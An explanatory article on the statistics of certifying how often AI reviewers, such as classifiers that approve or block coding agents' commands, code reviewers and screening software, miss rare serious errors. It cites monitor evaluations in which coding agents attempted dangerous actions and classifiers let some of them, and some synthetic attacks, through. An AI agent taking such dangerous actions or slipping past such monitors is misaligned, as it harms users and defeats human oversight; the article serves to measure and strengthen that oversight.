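# How much evidence it takes to certify an AI reviewer's miss rate for rare, serious errors

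## What is a reviewer's miss rate?

An AI reviewer is an AI system that passes or flags work by people or other AI systems. Its miss rate is the probability that it passes a piece of work, given that the work contains an error it should flag. The miss rate matters most when the reviewer replaces a human check, because nobody may look at the work again after it passes.

Several kinds of AI reviewer are already in daily use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that stands in for a human approver, allowing or blocking potentially harmful commands proposed by a coding agent (a program that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer). Other systems check finished work. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a code reviewer at OpenAI that by October 2025 handled more than 100,000 proposed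 code changes a day from outside the company. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report on a system that reviewed 22,977 papers for the AAAI-26 conference in less than a day, looking for errors in their mathematics, evaluations and presentation. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) used Norwegian data to test software that gives each mammography screening examination a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of breast cancer.

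These systems differ in what happens after a pass. A command that the classifier allows runs at once. The AI reviews at AAAI-26 carried no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the first randomised trial of AI in a mammography screening programme, where examinations that the software rated low or intermediate risk went to one radiologist and high-risk ones went to two. A radiologist therefore still looked at every cancer that the software had scored low.

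### The four possible outcomes

A case is defective if it contains an error the reviewer should flag, and sound otherwise. The reviewer either flags it or passes it. An assessor needs an independent method, called the reference standard, to determine which cases are defective. Larsen and colleagues, for instance, used later diagnoses. They counted an examination as a cancer case if doctors found cancer at the follow-up to screening or, in most cases, within the next two years.

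Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000,000 cases, of which 100 are defective. It flags 90 of the defective cases and passes the other 10. It also wrongly flags 1,000 sound cases.

| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defective** | 10 (misses) | 90 (catches) | 100 |
| **Sound** | 998,900 | 1,000 (false alarms) | 999,900 |
| **Total** | 998,910 | 1,090 | 1,000,000 |

The miss rate, which statisticians also call the false-negative rate, is the share of defective cases that the reviewer misses. Using only the top row of the table, it is 10 out of 100, or 10 per cent. Medical researchers usually report its complement, the share of defective cases that the reviewer catches, which is 90 per cent here. They call it sensitivity, and machine-learning researchers call it recall. The false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the reviewer flags, here 1,000 out of 999,900, or about 0.1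 per cent. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are defective, here 1 in 10,000.

The escape rate is the share of all cases that are both defective and passed: 10 out of 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. It follows from two of the other quantities:

escape rate = prevalence × miss rate

In the example, 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000. The identity holds for any table of this kind because the number of defective cases is the numerator of the prevalence and the denominator of the miss rate, so it cancels.

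People who live with the consequences of errors will mostly care about the escape rate, but it depends on the incoming work as much as on the reviewer. If the work improves until only 10 cases in a million are defective, the escape rate drops to 1 in a million although the reviewer has not changed. If the work gets worse and 1 case in 100 is defective, the same reviewer lets through 1,000 defects in every million cases. A low escape rate is therefore weak evidence of a low miss rate, and an assessor who wants to know how the reviewer will do on different work needs the miss rate itself.

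Published figures with similar names often use a different denominator, such as the number of flags. In the example, 1,000 of the 1,090 flags are wrong, so 92 per cent of flags are false alarms even though the false alarm rate is 0.1 per cent. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI paper reviewers by planting errors in 30 recent scientific papers, defines its "false-positive rate" as a share of flags. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) likewise reports that engineers marked less than 1 per cent of a code reviewer's findings as incorrect. That figure helps people decide whether to read the findings, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

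Counts of passes and flags do not establish a miss rate either. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own command reviewer, in which 720 of a coding agent's 10,000 actions went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. These figures correspond to the bottom row of the table. The 713 approved actions could include no dangerous ones or dozens. Users' impressions have a similar limitation. In the AAAI-26 survey, 49.4 per cent of the committee members who responded agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0 per cent disagreed. That is good reason to think that misses happened, but calculating a rate would require a count of the errors in the papers.

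Where a reviewer produces a score, the miss rate also depends on the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. Larsen and colleagues had 937 cancers among 117,709 examinations, a prevalence of about 0.8 per cent. With the newer of the two software versions they tested, flagging only the top score of 10 would have missed 159 cancers, or 17 per cent, and raised a false alarm on about 10 per cent of the examinations without cancer. Flagging every score from 8 upwards would have missed 77 cancers, or 8 per cent, but raised the false alarm rate to 31 per cent. Developers deliberately choose how to balance misses against false alarms. For OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall to reduce false alarms because, they argued, developers will bypass a noisy tool. They also warn that teams might come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

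### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the reviewer gets right. The reviewer in the example gets 90 defective and 998,900 sound cases right, so it is 99.9 per cent accurate. A reviewer that passes every case would be wrong only on the 100 defective ones, so its accuracy would be 99.99 per cent. It scores higher than the reviewer that catches 90 per cent of defects because it raises no false alarms. Even if the first reviewer raised no false alarms either, its accuracy would be 99.999 per cent, only 0.009 percentage points higher than that of the reviewer that catches no defects.

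Meteorologists ran into this problem in the nineteenth century. In 1884 Lieutenant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 tornado forecasts, of which 100 called for tornadoes, and claimed that between 95.6 and 98.6 per cent of such forecasts were accurate. Forecasting "no tornadoes" every time would have scored about as well, according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*. Murphy's *The Finley Affair* (1996) recounts how critics used other measures to show that percentage correct was the wrong one for this purpose. One alternative subtracts the false alarm rate from the detection rate. Finley's forecasts score 52 per cent on it, according to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre. The false alarm rate was low because there were so many quiet days, so the forecasts caught little more than half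 of the tornadoes.

The same effect appears in figures that look more specific than accuracy. Larsen and colleagues report that 99.9 per cent of examinations with a low score, from 1 to 7, had no cancer. This is correct and reassuring for a woman with a low score. But 99.2 per cent of all examinations had no cancer, so the figure would be about that high even if the scores were unrelated to cancer. Of the cancers, 77, or one in twelve, still received a low score.

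### Estimating a rate and certifying it

The 10 per cent in the example is an estimate. Another 100 defective cases from the same source might well have produced 7 misses or 14, since chance affects which defects come up. An upper confidence bound allows for that chance. To calculate one, a statistician tries higher and higher true miss rates and works out how often a reviewer with each rate would do at least as well as the one observed. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 16.4 per cent would miss 10 or fewer of 100 defective cases about one time in twenty, and a reviewer with a higher rate would do so less often. The 95 per cent upper bound is therefore about 16.4 per cent.

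The "95 per cent" describes how reliable the method is. If many assessors each tested a reviewer on a fresh sample and calculated a bound in this way, at most 5 per cent of their bounds would fall below the true rate. A particular assessor cannot tell whether their bound is one of these. Saying that there is a 95 per cent probability that this reviewer's miss rate is below 16.4 per cent is a different claim, which requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test began. The bound applies to the reviewer's underlying rate, and the share of errors missed in a future batch can exceed it. A reviewer whose true rate is 16 per cent could easily miss 20 of the next 100 defective cases.

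The calculation also assumes that the tested cases resemble those the result will apply to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the command classifier missed 7 per cent of synthetic attacks built to defeat it, and warns readers not to treat this as the miss rate on real traffic. Testing more synthetic attacks would make the 7 per cent estimate more precise, but it would not show how often the classifier misses the mistakes that agents make unprompted.

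Certifying a miss rate is stricter than estimating it. The assessor first fixes a limit, say 15 per cent, and certifies the reviewer only if the evidence rules out a rate above it. The example reviewer has an estimated rate of only 10 per cent, but it fails because its upper bound is 16.4 per cent. It would pass if the limit were 20 per cent. Failing means that 10 misses in 100 defective cases are too little evidence to rule out a true rate above 15 per cent, not that the true rate is that high. Even with no misses in 100 defective cases, the upper bound would be about 3 per cent, by a shortcut called the rule of three.

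Most published figures for AI reviewers are adequate estimates. The best system that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, a GPT-5.5 model with long, detailed instructions, detected 91.1 per cent of the mathematical errors planted in machine-learning papers, with a margin of about 10 percentage points either way. Its estimated miss rate is therefore 9 per cent, with an interval that reaches up to about 19 per cent. This result is useful for choosing between reviewers, but it is not precise enough to guarantee a miss rate below 10 per cent. Zubeldia and colleagues present their rates as estimates for two small sets of papers. Samples can be just as small for reviewers in production. Anthropic's first estimate of its command classifier's miss rate on real dangerous actions, 17 per cent, is based on 52 actions.

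### Why severity matters

So far every defect has counted the same, but review systems are usually built mainly to catch serious ones. Anthropic grades the harm that an agent's action could do on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a production database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. Severe harm is rare even in sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline has already flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with the classifier switched on, 2.4 per cent contained harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested.

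Researchers also use "severity" to mean how easy an error is to notice. Zubeldia and colleagues grade their planted errors as subtle, clear or blatant, from a typo up to an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper, and find that every capable system's detection rate rises along this scale. But a damaging error can be hard to notice, so this result doesn't show that reviewers are best at catching the most damaging errors. Anthropic describes a one-line code change that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a production service. Its code reviewer flagged the change, but the engineer concerned said afterwards that they would not have caught it.

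The overall miss rate can therefore be higher or lower than the rate for the errors that matter most. In one test of OpenAI's command reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues found that it caught 99.3 per cent of three kinds of attack, but 90.2 per cent when they included other kinds, such as destructive deletions. They explain that the reviewer let cases through mainly because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If they are right, it missed fewer serious cases than the overall figure suggests, but the miss rate also depends on what the assessor counts as defective. When only the top score counted as a flag, the newer mammogram software missed 6.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but 55.5 per cent of the 200 that were found only later. The combined miss rate of 17 per cent is far too low for the second group, where an additional reviewer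 could have helped most.

In the running example, suppose that 5 of the 100 defects could cause serious harm. The 10 defects the reviewer missed may include none of those five or all of them, so an overall miss rate of 10 per cent could go with a serious-error miss rate anywhere from zero to 100 per cent. An assessor would have to examine the serious defects separately, and there are only five of them in a million reviews.

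## How many defects must a reviewer catch to prove a low miss rate?

A reviewer must catch 299 defective cases without a miss before an assessor can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that its miss rate is at most 1 per cent. The number is 29 for a limit of 10 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. These numbers apply when cases are independent, so that missing one defect makes the reviewer no more likely to miss the next.

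### The rule of three

Suppose that a reviewer misses each defective case with probability p. It catches a single case with probability 1 − p, and it catches n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. With a miss rate of 10 per cent, it would catch 10 in a row about 35 per cent of the time, but 29 in a row less than 5 per cent of the time. After a clean run of n cases, the 95 per cent upper bound is the miss rate at which a run that good would have had a probability of exactly 5 per cent:

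(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The equation then reduces to np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells one of their examples. Radiologists had long used a contrast agent that caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report then described 167 patients who had received a new agent without any such reaction. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8 per cent. That is twelve times the known risk of the old agent, so 167 patients were far too few to show that the new one was as safe.

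Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting more than 30 operations without complications. In smaller samples, the rule overstates the bound. After 10 clean cases, it gives 30 per cent, while the exact equation gives 26 per cent. The usual interval of an estimate plus or minus two standard errors doesn't work for a record without misses, because the estimated standard error is zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) makes the same point about clinical studies without adverse events.

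### Records that contain misses

An assessor can still certify a reviewer that misses one defect, but needs a longer record to do it. Engineers allow for failures in the same way when they plan reliability demonstration tests. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Demonstration Test Design* describes plans that set the number of allowable failures in advance, and the product passes if it fails no more than that many times.

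The calculation uses the exact Clopper-Pearson bound, the method behind the earlier figure of 16.4 per cent for 10 misses in 100 cases. For one miss, the bound is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

where the first term is the probability of no misses and the second is the probability of exactly one. Each further miss adds another term. The table gives the smallest number of defective cases that will support each limit at 95 per cent confidence.

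| Limit on the miss rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses | Three misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 | 46 | 61 | 76 |
| 5 per cent | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 |
| 1 per cent | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |

Each column has a formula like the rule of three. The upper bound is roughly 4.7/n for one miss, 6.3/n for two and 7.8/n for three. Small samples with several misses give very loose bounds. For example, Anthropic first estimated its command classifier's miss rate at 17 per cent on 52 dangerous actions. That corresponds to 9 misses, which gives an upper bound of about 28 per cent.

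### What more confidence costs

The sample size grows in proportion to 1/p, so a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many defects. Extra confidence is cheaper. For a limit of 1 per cent, a clean run has to be this long:

| Confidence | Defective cases without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 69 |
| 90 per cent | 230 |
| 95 per cent | 299 |
| 99 per cent | 459 |
| 99.9 per cent | 688 |

Going from 95 to 99 per cent confidence increases the required sample by about half and cuts the chance of certifying a reviewer whose true miss rate is at the limit from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100. The larger sample is usually worthwhile when a wrong certificate would have serious consequences.

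The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two confidence levels for different purposes. Its guidance for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), says that showing a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 demands at 99 per cent confidence takes about 46,000 tests without failure. ONR expects this kind of confidence when an operator justifies a safety system. For the best estimates in a plant's risk model, 50 per cent confidence may be enough, which takes about 7,000 tests. A system with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass the shorter test half the time, so that test would be a poor basis for a guarantee.

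### Why good reviewers fail

The confidence level limits how often a bad reviewer passes, but not how often a good one fails. Suppose a reviewer has a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit of 1 per cent. Its chance of passing the test by catching 299 defects in a row is 0.995^299, or about 22 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing, it would need a true miss rate of about 0.075 per cent, roughly one-thirteenth of the limit.

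Statisticians call the chance that a sufficiently good reviewer passes the power of the test. An assessor can raise it by collecting more cases and allowing some misses, as in these plans for a limit of 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence:

| Defective cases | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5 per cent | Chance of passing if it is 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22 per cent | 74 per cent |
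| 473 | 1 | 32 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 628 | 2 | 39 per cent | 97 per cent |
| 773 | 3 | 46 per cent | 99 per cent |
| about 1,940 | 12 | 82 per cent | over 99 per cent |

To plan a test, the assessor therefore needs a realistic guess at the true miss rate, perhaps from a pilot study, as well as the limit and the confidence level. The minimum of 299 cases suits only a reviewer that hardly ever misses a defect. If the guess is 0.1 per cent, 473 cases will probably be enough. If it is 0.5 per cent, the assessor should plan for nearly 2,000 or accept a looser limit.

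Deciding which of two systems is better takes even more cases. The same mathematics applies to tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models, which Kaur (2026) studies in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, with 80 per cent power, takes about 3,679 prompts for each system.

### Stopping when the record looks good

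All these plans fix the number of cases and the allowable misses beforehand. An assessor may be tempted to check the results as they come in and stop when they look favourable. The 5 per cent error rate then no longer holds, even though each calculation looks correct.

A reviewer whose true miss rate is exactly 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 299-case test. If it fails and the assessor discards the record and starts again with 299 new cases, it has another 5 per cent chance. Over ten attempts, its chance of passing at least once is about 40 per cent. Keeping all the data reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the assessor extends the test to 473 cases after one miss, 628 after two and 773 after three, and certifies the reviewer as soon as the record meets any row of the table, the chance of a pass is about 11 per cent. Further extensions would raise it. Giving up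 early on a reviewer that has missed too many cases doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it can only make a pass less likely.

The simplest repair is to divide the permitted error probability among a few planned looks. An assessor who wants four looks can give each 1.25 per cent, which raises the number of cases needed in a clean record at the first look from 299 to 437. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how AI models work, extends this idea to unlimited looks by giving each successive look a smaller share, so that the shares add up to the permitted total. The result is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold simultaneously with the stated confidence. But the paper's version uses a general-purpose margin of error that does not narrow when the miss rate is close to zero, so certifying a 1 per cent limit would take about 139,000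 cases without a miss.

A better method for rare misses treats the test as a series of bets. The assessor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the miss rate is 1 per cent or more. If the assessor bets half the stake each time, each catch multiplies the stake by 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 1.005, and each miss multiplies it by 1 + 0.5 × (0.01 − 1) = 0.505. If the hypothesis is true, the stake does not grow on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The assessor may therefore check after every case and certify the reviewer as soon as the stake reaches 20.

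A record with no misses reaches 20 after 601 cases, about twice the fixed minimum, and each miss adds about 137 catches to the requirement. In return, the assessor does not have to guess the true miss rate beforehand. A reviewer with a true rate of 0.5 per cent will eventually pass, after about 1,940 cases on average, although an unlucky one could take much longer.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) averages products of this kind over different bet sizes to decide when developers may stop testing an AI system. It bounds the probability that the next session will produce a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen, which is not the same as a miss rate. On records of real coding agents, its bound was tighter than a standard one that is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, so a bound that allows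 for repeated looks need not be looser if the method suits the data. The assessor also does not have to justify when they stopped, because *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a bound is valid at all times if and only if it is valid at any stopping time chosen from the data.

### Prior beliefs and clean records

A Bayesian calculation of the probability that a reviewer's miss rate is low has to start from a prior, a distribution that describes which miss rates were plausible before the test. The usual choice is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, which is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* misses and *b* catches. After *n* catches and no misses, the assessor adds *n* to *b*.

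With a = b = 1, every miss rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally plausible at the start. A clean run of n cases then leaves a 95 per cent probability that the miss rate is below about 3/(n + 1), almost the same limit as the rule of three gives. This is only one of several priors that statisticians regard as uninformative, and Winkler and colleagues show that these priors give very different limits after a clean run. With a = b = 0.5, also a standard choice, about 190 clean cases are enough for a 1 per cent limit, instead of 298. As a and b shrink towards zero, the 95 per cent limit after any clean run shrinks towards zero too.

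This happens because smaller values of a and b concentrate the prior probability near the two extremes, a reviewer that misses nothing and one that misses everything. The first few catches nearly rule out a reviewer that misses everything, so the remaining probability is concentrated near a miss rate of zero. None of these priors is realistic, since each assigns half its probability to miss rates above 50 per cent.

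Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior based on actual knowledge. In their contrast agent example, a doctor expects the new agent to have the same risk as the old one, 0.15 per cent, and is 95 per cent sure that the risk is below 0.75 per cent. After the 167 clean cases, the doctor can be 95 per cent sure that it is below 0.11 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent under the rule of three. Most of that gain comes from assuming that the new agent resembles the old one, so that gain is only as reliable as the reasons for the assumption. Priors built from an earlier version of a reviewer have the same problem.

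They also warn that a cautious bound on an error rate can lead people to underestimate a risk. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8 per cent, while using the mean of a distribution informed by medical experts put it at 5.3 per cent. The danger to the child looked smaller under the higher false-positive rate, even though that rate had seemed the safe assumption. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that pessimism compounds when probabilities are combined. An assessor who multiplied an upper bound on prevalence by an upper bound on the miss rate would therefore get an escape rate more pessimistic than the stated confidence suggests.

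Kaur compares two possible harm rates, 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent, given 520 prompts without a harmful output. That result is 0.77 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand would still give the higher one a 44 per cent chance. If the rates were 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the same result would cut the chance of the higher rate from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent.

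The evidence in the first case is weak partly because the two rates differ only by a factor of two. But even if the alternative were a system that never failed, 520 clean trials would only reduce the chance of a 0.1 per cent rate from 50 to 37 per cent, because failures that rare would probably not show up in so small a test. Shifting the odds between Kaur's two rates tenfold takes 4,602 clean trials when the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, and 46,049 when they are 0.01 and 0.005 per cent.

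### Can testing alone show a very low failure rate?

By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion would take 3 billion trials without a failure. Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot establish rates this low for software. Their targets came from aviation, where regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in 30 years.

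Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that has run for some time without failing. If failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and the observer starts with no knowledge of that rate, there is an even chance that the program will run for as long again before it fails. An even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore takes a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. This result depends on a particular uninformative prior, which is open to Winkler and colleagues' objection. Switching to the equivalent of the a = 0.5 prior would cut the test to a third, or 38,000 years. That is still impractically long, so Littlewood and Strigini were right that quibbles about the prior do not solve the problem.

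Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach a similar conclusion without a prior. They calculate that a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to 114 years. They also consider whether the improvement from finding and fixing bugs could replace testing. They extrapolate the trend observed in one experimental program until the predicted failure rate is low enough, which requires removing 23 bugs. Finding the last of these would take 340,000 years by itself.

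Both papers examine evidence other than testing. A manufacturer might argue that its development method has always produced reliable systems. Assuming no other knowledge of the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of another success after n successes at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92 per cent after ten. A mathematical proof could do better, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. This is a serious obstacle for AI reviewers, because a proof would need a formal definition of every error the reviewer should flag. Redundant programs would help greatly if they failed independently, but Butler and Finelli cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together much more often than independence would predict.

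The argument is strong for flight software, but two of its premises fit AI reviewers less well. The first is the required failure rate. A flight control system has to work continuously, whereas a reviewer matters only when a defective case arrives. If 1 case in 10,000 is defective, a reviewer with a miss rate of 1 per cent lets through one defective case per million reviewed. Nuclear shutdown systems also act only on demand, and testing does support numerical claims about them. ONR highly recommends statistical testing for these systems, but it also wants evidence about design and production. It treats 1 failure in 10,000 demands as the best claim an operator can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful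 case, though probably impractical in others.

The second premise is that tests take about as long as real use. Butler and Finelli show that if a system receives one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, even their one in a billion target takes only 16 days. They set this case aside because real-time systems are rarely so slow or so quick to test. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* describes research on simulated hardware that could allow massively concurrent testing of nuclear control software. It also promises test acceleration "capable of breaking all current limits", but gives no figures for the failure rates this would demonstrate.

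AI reviewers are well suited to such testing because identical copies can work on different cases at once. To certify a miss rate of 0.01 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, a reviewer would have to catch 29,956 defects without a miss. If each review took a minute, 100 copies could finish in five hours. But Butler and Finelli note that a tester must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. For an AI reviewer, the tester must find 29,956 defective cases that are representative of those it will meet in use, and confirm by some other method that each one is defective.

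## Why must evidence be counted in defects and not in reviews?

A reviewer can miss an error only when the case contains one, so the n in every bound so far is the number of defective cases. Correctly reviewing sound cases does not increase n.

The algebra makes this exact. Suppose a reviewer receives D defective cases and misses x of them, and receives S sound cases and flags y of them. If q is the prevalence, f the false alarm rate and p the miss rate, the probability of these results is proportional to

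q^D (1 − q)^S × f^y (1 − f)^(S−y) × p^x (1 − p)^(D−x)

The miss rate appears only in the last factor, which contains D and x but not S or y. Every possible miss rate therefore fits the sound cases equally well, however many there are. Sound cases would be evidence about misses only if an assessor assumed a link between the two kinds of error, such as that a reviewer with few false alarms also misses few defects. For a given reviewer, the opposite is usually true, because raising the threshold for flagging a defect reduces false alarms but increases misses.

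### How many reviews it takes

An assessor can work out how many reviews are needed by dividing the required number of defects by their prevalence. Medical researchers plan studies this way. In *What is the significance of a new breast mass*, the researchers needed 73 women with cancer to estimate a sensitivity of 95 per cent to within 5 percentage points. About 20 per cent of the women referred to their centre with a new breast mass had cancer, so they planned for 73/0.2 = 365 women. With a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, they would have needed 730,000. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* points out that measuring false alarms, by contrast, takes a larger sample when the disease is common.

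The table applies the same division to a reviewer that misses nothing, at 95 per cent confidence.

| Prevalence | Reviews for a 10 per cent limit (29 defects) | Reviews for a 1 per cent limit (299 defects) | Reviews for a 0.1 per cent limit (2,995 defects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,900 | 29,900 | 299,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 29,000 | 299,000 | 2,995,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 290,000 | 2,990,000 | 29,950,000 |
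| 1 in 100,000 | 2,900,000 | 29,900,000 | 299,500,000 |

At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, it takes about 3 million reviews on average to collect the 299 defects needed to certify a 1 per cent limit on the miss rate. An assessor who wants a 95 per cent chance of receiving at least that many defects should plan for about 3.3 million reviews.

Busy reviewers reach such volumes quickly. At 100,000 outside changes a day, OpenAI's code reviewer would get through 3 million in a month. Identifying the defects, including those the reviewer missed, is harder. An expert who spent ten minutes on each case would need 500,000 hours, or about 280 years of full-time work, to examine 3 million.

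In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with flaws that were much more common. They built AI scanners that read transcripts of AI agents attempting standard test tasks and flag flaws in the tests, such as an answer left where the agent could find it. They calculated that about 100 confirmed flaws would give a usable estimate of a scanner's sensitivity, to within roughly 8.5 percentage points. Even if one transcript in ten contained a flaw, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many. The researchers deliberately read a high proportion of flagged transcripts to make flaws easier to find, but they still confirmed no more than 62 of any one type.

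A second AI system could label the cases more cheaply, but when defects are rare, its false alarms can outnumber the real defects. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a labeller that wrongly marks 0.1 per cent of acceptable posts as violations. If 0.1 per cent of posts really are violations, about half of the posts it marks are acceptable. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the same labeller would produce about 3,000 false defects in 3 million cases, alongside 300 real ones. An AI reviewer would correctly pass nearly all of the 3,000, but each pass would look like a miss, so a reviewer with a true miss rate of 10 per cent would appear to miss over 90 per cent. A person could remove the false defects by checking all 3,300, but this would not recover any real defects the labeller overlooked.

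Testing on known defects avoids having to search for them. Trębacz and colleagues did this when they measured how OpenAI's code reviewer performed with different amounts of computing. They used issues that an earlier review model had raised and people had confirmed. They acknowledge that such a test cannot be used to judge any new problem the reviewer finds. It also excludes bugs that both the earlier model and the people overlooked, so it measures the miss rate only for known bugs.

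### Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions

In March 2026, Anthropic published an evaluation of Claude Code's command classifier that used far more sound cases than defective ones. The company measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' coding agents, and misses on 52 real dangerous actions supplemented with synthetic attacks. Anthropic explains that the set of dangerous actions is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone then has to capture and label the attempt. Trębacz and colleagues had the same difficulty with OpenAI's command reviewer. Real traffic contained too few dangerous cases, so they used it only to measure approval rates and used synthetic data to test whether the reviewer caught dangerous actions.

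Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of the ordinary actions and allowed 17 per cent of the dangerous ones. About 40 false alarms in 10,000 actions give a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 per cent for the false-alarm rate. If the classifier missed nine of the 52 dangerous actions, the interval for its miss rate runs from about 8 to 30 per cent. (The upper end is slightly above the 28 per cent given earlier because this interval is two-sided.) Testing another million ordinary actions would not narrow the miss-rate interval. Halving its width would take a sample of about 200 dangerous actions.

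The imbalance also matters for design decisions. The classifier first applies a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower stage that rechecks whatever the filter blocked. Adding the slower stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent and raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The drop in false alarms amounts to about 810 actions in the sample of 10,000, while the rise in the miss rate is based on only five or six additional misses.

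A rate of 6.6 per cent does not match a whole number of misses in 52 actions, since three would be 5.8 per cent and four would be 7.7 per cent. Anthropic may have averaged several runs of the classifier over the same actions, but it does not say so. If it did average them, the count of nine misses is also approximate. Repeated runs show how consistent a classifier is, but they add no new dangerous actions, so the sample size is still 52.

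The 17 per cent figure may also be too low. Anthropic took the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may be worse at catching those. Anthropic also tuned the first stage and compared alternative designs on the same set, which tends to make results better on that set than on new cases.

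### Auditing a random sample of passed cases

An assessor who cannot examine 3 million cases might check a random sample of the cases the reviewer passed. If a sample of 3,000 contains no defects, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the defect rate among passed cases.

This may be all that someone who relies on passed work needs to know, but when defects are rare, it is very weak evidence about the miss rate. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a reviewer that catches nothing would have a clean audit with a probability of 0.9999^3,000, or about 74 per cent. For a reviewer that catches 90 per cent of defects, the probability is 97 per cent. An assessor who initially thought the two kinds of reviewer equally likely would, after a clean audit, still see a 43 per cent chance that the reviewer catches nothing.

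When defects and false alarms are both rare, the defect rate among passes is about the prevalence times the miss rate. To certify a miss rate of 1 per cent at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the audit must rule out a defect rate above 1 in a million, which takes about 3 million clean passes. Even ruling out a reviewer that catches nothing takes about 30,000 clean passes.

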